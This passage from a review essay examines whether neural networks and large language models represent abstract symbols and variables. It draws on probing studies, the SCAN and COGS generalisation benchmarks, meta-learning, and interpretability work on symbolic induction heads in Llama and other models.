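They made synthetic images of shapes that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or a ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and edge (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations had an invented name, such as "dax" for a horizontal arrangement of clean-edged ovals. They used 1,000 training images per class and five image networks. Three networks were already trained on large collections of photographs or captioned images, and two were trained from scratch. Linear classifiers on the networks' outputs predicted the class and each feature.

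*Groundedness* requires the name a system gives an image to depend on the right features of that image. Lovering and Pavlick generated images that were identical except for one feature, and the systems named about 98% of them correctly. They then gave each class its own colour in 99% of its training images. On test images where colour no longer indicated class, the pretrained networks scored about 75%, against 5.6% for guessing. The drop is compatible with symbols, since a system with explicit symbols can also learn a misleading correlation.

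They used the transfer test again to check whether "vertical" is the *same type* in different images, fitting a probe for layout on clean ovals alone and trying it on other shapes and edges. Across the features, accuracy on unseen classes was around 75% after this narrow training and higher when the probe had seen 15 of the 18 classes. Chance accuracy was a third or a half, depending on the feature.

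*Modularity* requires that removing one feature leave the others intact. Lovering and Pavlick deleted the direction in the activations that best separated a feature's values. The probe for that feature then did little better than guessing, while the probes for the other two mostly stayed above the researchers' pass mark of 75%. After narrow training, the deletion sometimes damaged the other features too.

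All five networks failed the test of *causality*. Once the directions that encode layout are deleted, a network should confuse a dax with a "slup", which differs from it only in layout, but still tell it from a "blick", which has a different shape. But the networks still got the layout right far more often than chance, and deleting more directions made them worse at everything.

The network therefore had information available for naming besides what the layout probe used. Suppose a network records layout twice, as (1, 1) for horizontal and (−1, −1) for vertical. If the probe reads the first number and the naming step reads the second, setting the first to zero stops the probe from detecting layout but leaves the name unchanged. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "dax" as a separate symbol alongside "oval" and "horizontal", with the name depending only on that combined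 symbol.

They looked for signs that earlier layers build these combined symbols from their parts. The networks did recognise the parts before the combinations, and overall error rates were close to those expected. But in most networks, a classifier for the whole class and the combined probes for its parts made mistakes on different images until the last layer.

The removal method may also explain the failure, because it deletes only linear information and the researchers applied it only to the networks' final outputs. They therefore left the question of causality open, and newer methods might answer it differently. The researchers also added the classifier that did the naming, so the failure is weak evidence about how the networks use these features in their own later layers.

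The tests don't cover binding either. A dax is horizontal, oval and clean-edged, and the order of these properties doesn't matter, so the images contain nothing like the difference between cats chasing dogs and dogs chasing cats. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge this limit and regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's criteria. The successes suggest that a network can represent a part in much the same way when the other parts change.

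### Identical, or similar enough?

Lovering and Pavlick count 75% accuracy on unseen classes as a pass, but some classicists require more. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* adopts a strict definition of compositionality, under which a system must understand "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" using the same representations of the words and the two roles, and the same functions for combining them. The paper contrasts this with a permissive definition that almost all modern networks meet automatically.

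Fodor argued that similarity can't replace identity. Suppose two people agree about George Washington except that only one of them thinks he had false teeth. If their concepts of Washington are similar because they share most of their beliefs about him, those shared beliefs must be identical. If the beliefs are merely similar too, we need another explanation of what makes them similar. Fodor made the same point about vectors. Two people's concepts of Nixon can lie close together on a scale of crookedness only if both people have that scale.

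This argument is strong for comparisons between minds but weaker within a single network, where the same units represent "cats" and "dogs" as subjects and the same weights read both. If one readout assigns both vectors to the subject role, they are identical in that respect, however much they differ otherwise. Similarly, the voltage that stands for a 1 in a digital computer varies a little, but the circuits treat every voltage above a threshold alike, and we still say that computers use symbols.

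Fodor's condition that concepts are public also requires some tolerance of this kind. He warned against standards so strict that practically every token of a concept would belong to a different type. Lovering and Pavlick therefore require a single procedure that assigns every instance of a concept to the same discrete type, even if the instances' vectors aren't identical.

For example, *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* used brain recordings to compare how strongly individual neurons distinguished two contexts when one pair of colours signalled them and when another pair did. Early in learning, a neuron's preference with one pair didn't predict its preference with the other. By the end, the correlation was 0.37. That is far from a perfect match, but a readout fitted on one pair of colours reliably worked on the other.

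How much variation a network can tolerate depends on what its later steps do. In the additive code, the readout gives 1 for role A and −1 for role B. If the filler shifts this score by at most 0.3, the score for A never falls below 0.7, and the network can identify the role for every filler. Now suppose each step shifts the score by 0.3 in the same direction and passes on the raw result. After four steps, the score for A has fallen from 1 to −0.2, and the network misidentifies A as B. If each step instead rounds the score to 1 or −1 before passing it on, the shifts don't accumulate and the network still identifies A correctly.

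A network that rounds could reason from turtles to rabbits to Ferraris, and through much longer chains, using vectors that are only roughly alike. Without rounding, it would fail on long chains, and after fewer steps with some fillers than with others. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that such inferences need something to stay the same, but it can be the result of the readout rather than the whole vector.

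The strict standard may also exclude people. If Lupyan is right that role-filler independence fits human thinking poorly, then human minds, which the classical view was meant to explain, would fail a test that requires it without exception. A very lenient standard would not distinguish symbols from pattern matching. Studdiford and Lupyan expect a pattern-matching system to have partial role-filler independence, so they would also expect it to score slightly above chance on a transfer test. Even a code without a shared representation of the role can beat chance when the new fillers resemble the old ones.

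Comparing a network's performance on new and familiar fillers is more informative. If the network does as well on the new ones, even when they have little in common with the familiar ones, its representation of the role is invariant enough for that task.

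## Do networks handle fillers they have never seen in a role?

To compare new fillers with familiar ones, researchers have to know which fillers a network has seen in which roles. They can control this by writing the training data themselves. For example, they might include "hedgehog" as a subject but never as an object, use other nouns in both roles, and then test the network on sentences with "hedgehog" as the object.

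Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain the reasoning with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand all 100 sentences, so no test on those sentences can tell them apart. Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence. Only the speaker who knows the rule can then understand that name with the other nine predicates.

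### Learning to jump

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) applied this idea to recurrent networks with a test called SCAN. The network translates commands into actions, so "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP and "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. A grammar with 13 words generates 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and withheld different commands in each experiment.

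| Commands withheld from training | Best average accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

In the last two experiments, training included the withheld command only on its own, along with all the combinations of the other verbs. The networks were trained on "run twice" and "walk twice", but they could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier, probably because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left". The networks had therefore been trained to produce LTURN in many contexts, but JUMP only in answer to "jump".

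The vectors inside one network fit this explanation, because they hardly group "jump" with the other verbs. The vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine of 0.73, while "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15 with its closest command, "run". Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the network had little evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking, so they added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with eight added commands and 88.4% with 32. A learner that already had a rule for "twice" shouldn't need so many examples.

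Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, generalised better on SCAN but also made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation.

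### The hedgehog as object

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to English. The network translates each sentence into a logical formula for who did what to whom. In training, "hedgehog" appears in only one sentence, as the subject of "A hedgehog ate the cake". The network is then tested on sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of difference between training and test sentences, with 1,000 sentences for each.

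A transformer trained only on this data scored 96% on ordinary test sentences and 35% on the gaps. Recurrent networks scored 99% on the ordinary sentences and 16% or 32% on the gaps, depending on their design. The transformer scored 31% on the hedgehog sentences, but 87% when the noun had to move from object to subject.

When Kim and Linzen gave the transformer 100 training examples for each such word instead of one, its score on the hedgehog sentences rose to 86%. The extra examples still showed "hedgehog" only as a subject, so practice with the new combination can't explain the improvement, though it could with "jump". The transformer therefore applied what it had learned about the word in one role to the other, which suggests that much of the original failure came from learning the word poorly.

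Training on more examples of single words did not help the networks handle new sentence structures. The training data included phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and every network scored zero when such a phrase was the subject. Almost all of the networks also failed on sentences with deeper nesting than in the training data, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".

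By 2023, other researchers had largely solved the tests with new words. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists several networks that scored between 95% and 99% on them. One group had raised a transformer's overall score from 35% to 81% by adjusting its training time and how it encodes word positions. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), passing the tests with new words amounts to learning to fill fixed templates. This is a limited form of compositionality, but it is close to what filler invariance requires.

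All the networks on Wu and colleagues' list still scored zero on "the cake on the plate" as a subject. The researchers traced much of this to how COGS writes its formulas. Each variable is numbered by its word's position in the sentence, so the variables for modified nouns always had the higher numbers typical of objects. The choice of number doesn't affect the meaning, just as renaming x as y doesn't change an equation. When the researchers moved some objects to the front of their sentences and inserted words like "um", the transformer's score rose from 0% to 20.5%. When they instead added subjects with other modifiers, such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", in the same notation, the score reached 82.7%.

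The second change makes the test easier, since it shows the network that subjects can have modifiers. But Wu and colleagues point out that a learner who has only seen modified objects could reasonably conclude that the language doesn't allow modified subjects. Even a trivial change in notation, removing the redundant "x _" before each number, raised the transformer's score from 74% to 92% on names it had seen only as subjects.

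In their revised test, ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues gave the variables random numbers and accepted any consistent renaming as correct. Both transformers and recurrent networks did worse with random numbers than with numbers tied to word positions. A system that treats variable names as arbitrary should do equally well with both, so these networks had been relying partly on position. They were small and trained from scratch, so later models could do better.

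### Practice with changing meanings

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer but changed how they trained it. They used *meta-learning*, in which a network practises on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. In each task, or episode, the network receives worked examples in an invented language and has to interpret new instructions in that language.

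In the language used to compare the network with people, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. Other words have similar meanings, and an instruction can combine several of them.

The transformer trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own random vocabulary and rules. Since "dax" could be a colour in one episode and an operation in the next, storing its meaning in the weights would have been useless. The network had to work out each meaning from the examples and hold it in its activations. After training, its weights stayed fixed when it was given new episodes.

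Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples and ten new instructions. People's answers matched the rules 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained transformers matched the rules 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and 100% when they took its most probable answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating "fep" as another colour word. This is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in the training answers at roughly the rate people made them.

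They also used the method on the older tests, changing the words' meanings from episode to episode. On "jump" in SCAN, the error rate was 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with meta-learning. On the COGS sentences with new words or new pairings of words, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. However, the meta-learning network got everything wrong on longer SCAN commands and new COGS structures. It had learned to put new fillers into familiar structures, but not to build larger ones. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar success on a smaller scale, where meta-learning enabled a network to handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

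### Is this human-like systematicity?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that it isn't. They examined 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni had kept out of training. Ignoring the words' arbitrary names, they found that 179 of the episodes used three operations that had already occurred together in a training episode. The network could therefore have memorised combinations of operations and used the examples only to match each word to its operation.

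This weakens any claim that the network can learn new rules, but it weakens the claim about fillers less. A network that memorised "repeat three times" and applied it to whichever colour the episode supplied would still be using one operation for many fillers. Lake and Baroni say their network doesn't automatically generalise to kinds of task outside its training. Comparing its accuracy on the 179 familiar episodes with that on the other 21 would show how much it depends on having seen the combination before.

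Woydt and colleagues' second objection concerns the network's errors. They ran it ten times on every instruction and found episodes where it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst episode, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice", although the examples showed that they differed. In another, it answered instructions with the same structure consistently for most choices of colour words, but for one choice it was right six times out of ten. That looks like a failure of filler invariance, since changing the colour shouldn't affect how the network groups the words.

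The three low scores come from the worst of 200 episodes, so they aren't typical. The network also appears to be the version that Lake and Baroni trained partly on human mistakes, which would make some inconsistency likely. But imitating people doesn't obviously explain why it confused "twice" with "thrice". Woydt and colleagues think a successful system should consistently avoid unsystematic errors. We don't know whether people would meet that standard, because nobody in this comparison tested them on the episodes where the network did worst.

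Woydt and colleagues accept that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Lake and Baroni's method has done this well for new words in familiar structures, but not for longer commands or more complex sentences. It also uses 100,000 specially designed training episodes, which Lake and Baroni admit are unlike a child's experience.

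### Symbols absent from training

In SCAN and COGS, the new word at least appears somewhere in training. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) analysed the harder case of symbols that never appear in training in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* Their tasks use templates, strings with variables that any symbol can fill. In the simplest task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. A network might train on AA, BB and AB, and then have to label CC and CD.

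They proved that an MLP trained in the usual way fails at this however much data it gets. To an MLP that treats each symbol as a separate item, CC has nothing in common with either AA or AB, so it has no reason to prefer one label. This supports Marcus's criticism of the networks of the 1990s. A transformer can also compare the positions in a string with each other. If each row of a matrix X represents the symbol at one position, then XXᵀ contains a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol and a 0 elsewhere:

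AA and CC both give [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

AB and CD both give [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The result depends on whether the symbols match and not on what they are. For a simplified transformer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant for the task, and δ sets how much risk of a larger error one accepts. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the chance that the most common filler appears in an example. If that chance is 1 in 100, √(1/ρ) is 0.1, and if it is 1 in 10,000, it is 0.01. More examples with the same few fillers therefore don't guarantee success. The proof is for a very wide network with one layer, in which training changes only the final weights, so it shows what attention makes possible and is not a direct account of how language models learn.

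Tasks are harder when the answer is an unseen symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues considered a transformer with one attention layer, trained to copy its input. Training it on A, B and C changes its weights mainly along the directions of their embeddings. In a space with many dimensions, the embedding of an unseen symbol D is nearly at right angles to all three, so this training barely helps the network copy D. They proved that progress on unseen symbols early in training shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The cause resembles Marcus's training independence, in which learning to copy nine digits did not help a network copy the tenth.

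Their remedy is to add one trainable number, b, to each attention head. If W is the matrix that a head ordinarily applies to the vector x it copies, the head now computes

x(W + bI) = xW + bx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Practice on A can increase b, and this makes the head better at copying D as well. A similar number in the part of the head that compares queries with keys makes it easier to detect that two symbols match.

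Together, the two changes added 288 parameters to the 117 million in GPT-2, an early language model. On several template tasks, the modified transformers needed about a tenth of the data. The modified GPT-2 also became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text, although that task barely tests abstract reasoning.

Adding an identity matrix may not always be necessary. Some attention heads in a GPT-2 trained on ordinary text already had a similar pattern. That model also learned to distinguish the templates ABA and ABB better than one that started from random weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest these heads might explain the advantage. If so, a transformer trained on ordinary text can learn a general way to match or copy symbols.

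### Invented alphabets

A large language model has usually seen every item in its vocabulary, so tests tend to put familiar items into unfamiliar arrangements. In a letter-string analogy, for example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" becomes "i j l", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such analogies about as well as people.

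The model could have relied on its familiarity with the alphabet, so researchers invented new alphabets. If the order is g, t, a, q, m, then "g t a" becomes "g t q", because q follows a. The relation is still "next letter", but the order of the letters has changed. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested GPT-3 on altered alphabets and larger steps between letters. They concluded that its earlier success might have come from reciting training data.

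In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on analogies that used shuffled alphabets or alphabets made of other symbols. They checked separately whether the models understood the new order. Like Hodel and West, they found that models did worse with these alphabets than with the ordinary one.

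Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models might have trouble with counting along an unfamiliar list rather than with analogy itself. GPT-4 solved the problems at roughly the human level when it could write and run code, but did significantly worse without it.

This result suggests that GPT-4 could infer the relation from the example, since the code had to express the right one. But the computer that ran the code is a symbol system, and it did the part GPT-4 had trouble with. If GPT-4 could reliably find the next letter only in the usual alphabet, its own way of computing "next" depended on the fillers. The counting explanation locates the failure more precisely, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had filler invariance.

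These results date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. A different task, using De Leeuw and colleagues' invented codes for digits, also required models to set aside what familiar signs usually mean. OpenAI's o1 already did far better on it than GPT-4o in 2025.

### What counts as never seen

Once a model has trained on a large part of the internet, researchers can rarely be sure that a filler is new to a role. T5, a language model Google released in 2019, scored 97% on the COGS sentences with new words after further training on COGS. But it had probably read about people liking hedgehogs before it saw the test. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own networks from scratch. SCAN and COGS are also available online, so later models may have trained on their questions and answers.

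Random items reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a given pair may well have occurred somewhere in trillions of tokens of training text. An identity-rule prompt with two complete examples and an incomplete one uses six different tokens, which allows more than 10²⁸ combinations, so the whole prompt is almost certainly new even if parts of it aren't. But the pattern ABA may still be very familiar from poems, code and puzzles. Griffiths and colleagues therefore call for tasks that are sufficiently different from those in the training data, and on which people and models start from a similar position.

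A model could score perfectly on such tasks, even with thousands of new fillers, without a representation of the role that all the fillers share. It could instead have one procedure for repeating names, another for numbers and a third for nonsense syllables, each of which works on new items of its own kind. Large models have room for many such procedures. Testing more varied fillers makes this explanation less plausible but can't rule it out, because enough separate procedures can produce any finite list of correct answers.

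Errors can reveal more than successes, as they did when a network could follow the command "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", but they aren't always decisive. Lake and Baroni compared their transformer with a symbolic program that knew the rules of the invented language and made human-like mistakes. They scored each by the log-likelihood it assigned to people's answers, where closer to zero is better. The transformer scored −358.1 and the symbolic program −357.2, a difference too small to favour either.

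## Abstract variables in a large language model

To find out whether a model uses one procedure for all tokens or many different ones, Yang and colleagues examined how it arrives at its answers in the identity-rule task. They mainly studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. It completed 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly.

### Three stages

Given the prompt "ga ti ga", "li na li", "wo fe", the correct answer is "wo". In the real prompts, a caret separates the items, and the model has to answer at the caret after "fe". Yang and colleagues propose that the model produces the answer in three stages.

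*Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the third item of each complete example. At the second "ga", the head compares syllables and finds the first "ga". The value it retrieves holds only the position of the earlier "ga" within its example, whereas a copying head would retrieve the syllable itself. The head therefore records that this item matches the first one, which makes it an A. It records the same at the second "li". If the pattern were ABB, the third item would match the second, and the head would record a B.

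At the final caret, *symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, attend to the third item of each complete example. Both items are A, so the heads predict that the missing item is also an A. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, then attend to the A of the incomplete example and copy its token, "wo". The predicted variable works as a pointer, because it indicates where the answer is without containing it.

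Yang and colleagues took the idea for the first stage from the *abstractor*, a modified transformer whose attention values are learned vectors that don't depend on the input tokens. They suggest that some of Llama's heads have learned to do much the same through ordinary training.

### Changing the variable but not the token

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues needed prompts that differ in their variables but not in the tokens that matter. They used pairs like this one:

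| Rule | First example | Second example | Incomplete example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | ga ti ga | li na li | wo fe | wo |
| ABB | ti ga ga | na li li | fe wo | wo |

The third items have the same syllables in both prompts but different variables, and the answer is "wo" both times. The researchers recorded a head's output on the ABB prompt and patched it into the run on the ABA prompt. If the head carries only the answer's syllable, the patch should make no difference, but if it carries the variable, the patch should push the model towards "fe", the B of the incomplete example in the ABA prompt.

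Their *causal mediation score* measures the size of that push:

s = [L\*(fe) − L\*(wo)] − [L(fe) − L(wo)]

L is the model's score for a token before the patch, and L\* is its score afterwards. Suppose "wo" scores 12 and "fe" scores 9 before the patch, and they score 11 and 10 afterwards. Then s is (10 − 11) − (9 − 12), which is 2. The model still answers "wo", so a head with a positive s influences the answer but may not decide it alone.

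Patching at the third items identifies abstraction heads, and patching at the final caret identifies symbolic induction heads. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two syllables, so that "wo fe" became "fe wo" and the ABA answer changed from "wo" to "fe". This time, patching should have an effect for heads that carry the syllable but not for heads that carry the variable.

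The effects appeared where the three-stage account predicts. Patching the variable had an effect in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the final caret, while patching the token had an effect in later layers at the final caret. A fairly small set of heads produced these effects. The first version of the paper averaged these scores over only 20 prompts, but Yang and colleagues later found the same pattern with 200. They also set the significance threshold high enough that chance alone would rarely produce even one significant head in the whole model.

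### Attention, similarity and ablation

The heads also attend to the expected positions. Across 1,378 correctly answered prompts for each rule, abstraction heads mostly attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items of the complete examples. Retrieval heads attended from the same caret to the item in the incomplete example that was the answer.

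For the similarity analysis, the researchers made four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, varying the rule and the order of the last two tokens independently. They then compared the similarities between the heads' outputs with two predicted patterns, one in which only the variable matters and one in which only the token does. The correlations were:

| Heads | Variable pattern | Token pattern |
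|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbolic induction heads in the middle stage apparently find the matching position in earlier examples and pass on whatever the abstraction heads left there, rather than looking for an earlier B and predicting the variable that came after it. In a further test, Yang and colleagues used the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. They found that the heads' queries and keys fit an item's position within its example (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) much better than they fit the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29).

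Finally, the researchers disabled the heads of each kind one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly every head in the model to get the same result. The experiment used 20 prompts at first and 40 in the extended version. It shows that the model needs these heads for the task, but patching is better evidence about what they carry.

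### Traces of the token

The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads carry some of the token's identity along with the variable, since they are somewhat more alike when two prompts share a token. To check whether the variable can still be read in the same way for every token, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the heads' outputs for 200 prompts and tested it on 200 others with entirely different tokens. The probe distinguished A from B with over 98% accuracy for both kinds of head.

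That is a pass on the transfer test of filler invariance. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran a version of the exchange test on three smaller models. These models often fail when they see only one example, so Wessel recorded the outputs of their symbolic induction heads on prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one. The two prompts followed the same rule and either shared tokens or had none in common. For ABA, accuracy changed as follows:

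| Model | No patch | Patch, shared tokens | Patch, different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27% | 82.5% | 56% |

In Llama, the patch worked equally well with different tokens. It lost about a third of its benefit in Gemma and about half in Qwen, so the output of these heads is partly tied to particular tokens, and this affects the answer. Models that can all learn the same rule therefore differ in how filler-invariant they are.

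In the extended version of their paper, Yang and colleagues leave open whether this leftover token information explains content effects. They found that the outputs of symbolic induction heads fit the variable pattern less well on prompts the model got wrong, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.63 on prompts it got right. That links a weaker variable code to mistakes. To link it to content effects, researchers would have to show that the model uses the same heads in problems about stoves and soup, and that it makes more mistakes when the heads' outputs retain more token information.

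### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers already knew of two kinds of head that resemble symbolic induction heads. One is the ordinary induction head, which continues literal repetitions. Yang and colleagues measured this tendency by showing the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. Across all heads, its correlation with the symbolic induction score was only 0.13 (0.11 in the extended version), so different heads seem to perform the two functions.

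The other kind of head produces *function vectors*, which Eric Todd and others described in 2023. Suppose a prompt gives the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small" and asks for the opposite of "clean". Researchers corrupt the prompt by replacing "hot" and "big" with unrelated words, so the examples no longer show opposites. They then patch in a head's average output from many intact prompts and measure how far the probability of "dirty" recovers. The heads that restore this probability best are function-vector heads, and the sum of their outputs is the function vector. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task.

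On the identity-rule task, function-vector scores correlated at 0.82 with symbolic induction scores (0.86 in the extended version). Yang and colleagues conclude that the two scores identify essentially the same heads. Some agreement was expected, because both scores come from patching heads at the final caret and checking whether the answer follows a different rule. But the function-vector score uses an average over many prompts, which can't contain the answer to any one of them. The overlap is therefore further evidence that the information these heads carry applies to many tokens.

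Function vectors are less abstract in another respect, because they depend on the format of the question. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, across open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to the vector from multiple-choice questions. Adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites to an open-ended prompt tended to make Llama 3.1 70B produce an opening bracket instead of an opposite.

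Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the 20 most invariant heads was among the 20 with the largest effect on the answer, and the two top-100 lists shared only six heads. Yang and colleagues used a single layout of carets and line breaks, so their heads might represent an A in that layout rather than an A in general. This is a reason to repeat their experiment with other layouts, but it isn't yet evidence that the experiment would fail, because Opiełka and colleagues didn't test identity rules.

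### A variable or a label for the rule?

The overlap with function vectors also makes it doubtful that "variable" is the right word. A function vector causes the rest of the model to perform a particular task, and a task like finding opposites has no A or B. In the identity-rule task, the third item is an A whenever the rule is ABA and a B whenever the rule is ABB. The heads could therefore encode either the variable or a label for the whole rule without changing the results so far. Yang and colleagues describe their probe as predicting the rule in one place and the variable in another. Both descriptions are correct, because in this design sorting the prompts by rule or by variable gives the same groups.

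A label could explain all the results. The abstraction heads could mark each example as "ABA", the symbolic induction heads could carry this label to the final caret, and the retrieval heads could respond to it by copying the first item. Patching the label "ABB" into the prompt would then change the answer from "wo" to "fe", a probe for the label would work on new tokens, and outputs with the same label would be similar. An instruction to copy the first item would explain the results equally well.

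On each of these readings, the representation is largely independent of the tokens, so the evidence for filler invariance still holds. The readings differ on whether the representation has parts. A model with variables could build the patterns ABCB and ABCC, and perhaps new patterns, from the same three variables, whereas a model with labels would need a separate label for each pattern, much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labelled "A&B". The model with labels would handle any syllable in a familiar pattern, but its ability to represent one pattern would not carry over to others.

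Wessel made one fixed function vector for each rule in Gemma 2 2B and added it to prompts that contained no examples, only two items to complete. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. With the retrieval heads disabled, it reached only 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB, so the model relied on these heads to turn the vector into an answer. These results don't show whether the ABA vector means "follow ABA" or "the next item is an A", because either would produce them.

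To distinguish the readings, researchers need patterns in which B doesn't always first appear in second place. For example, a prompt could follow AABA and end with the incomplete example "wo wo fe", where the right answer is "wo". Researchers could patch in the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from a prompt that follows ABAB, in which the missing fourth item is a B. If the heads carry the variable B, the model should answer "fe", the only B in the incomplete example. If they carry the label "ABAB" or an instruction to copy the second item, the model should still answer "wo", which is the second item. Outputs from an AABB prompt should produce "fe" on any reading, so researchers could use them to check that the patch works at all. The test assumes that the model assigns its variables in order of appearance, so that the second distinct item is always B.

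Li and Webb, who found abstraction heads in small networks trained from scratch, came close to such a test. They trained a probe on prompts with one rule and tested it on prompts with the other, which separates an item's variable from whether that item is the answer. But the A of the incomplete example comes first under both rules, so their probe could have detected the order of the items rather than their variables.

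### Other models, analogies and images

Yang and colleagues extended their analysis to 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the identity-rule task almost perfectly with ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no abstraction heads. They still had heads with high symbolic induction scores, so a high score at the final caret isn't enough to show that a model has computed variables at an earlier stage.

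The researchers also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two kinds of analogy. In letter strings, either the last letter moves one step forward in the alphabet or the first letter moves one step back. In verbal analogies, the model has to give a synonym or an antonym, so "idle" can be the right answer after either "lazy" or "energetic". The same three stages appeared in both tasks. With letter strings, the model seemed to retrieve a letter first and then use later MLP layers to compute its neighbour in the alphabet.

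The verbal analogies fit the label reading better. The two prompts in a pair differ in the relation between the words, which is a variable only in a loose sense. The heads were also more specialised than we would expect from one general mechanism. Heads with high symbolic induction scores for synonyms tended to have low scores for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63), whereas scores for ABA and ABB were positively correlated (0.54). *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a similar sequence in Gemma-2 2B without mentioning variables. The model first interprets each example in light of the others, then combines them into information about the task.

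Experiments with images avoid confusing a variable with a rule, because the index can change while the task stays the same. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of two objects, such as a red square and a blue circle, with a caption that described only the red square. The model had to describe the blue circle. The researchers then patched in head outputs from a picture with the two objects in swapped positions. The missing object was the blue circle in both pictures, so patching a head that carried its features would change nothing. Patching some heads in layers 18–21 instead pushed the model towards "red", the colour of the object that the original picture had at the position those heads indicated. Heads in layers 21–27 retrieved the features of the object at the indicated position.

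These position codes also passed a version of the constant-difference test. In pictures of four objects, Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the attention keys at two positions and used it to swap the positions' codes. When they did this in the layers with the retrieval heads, the model reported the colour of the wrong object 93–99% of the time, so a single difference worked for many combinations of colour and shape. This is good evidence for an index that is independent of what it points to, and related work on language models has found similar indices, called binding identifiers. But the model can take an object's position directly from the picture, whereas it has to compare "ga" with its neighbours to identify it as an A.

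## How models connect a variable to its current value

In an identity-rule prompt, the model has to find the syllable that currently fills A. A computer does much the same whenever a program uses a variable. It stores each value at an address in memory, records which address belongs to which variable, and reads the value at that address. The procedure is the same for every variable and value. Language models face a similar task in ordinary text. If a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, a model has to keep track of who lives where to answer a question about Bob.

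### Binding identifiers

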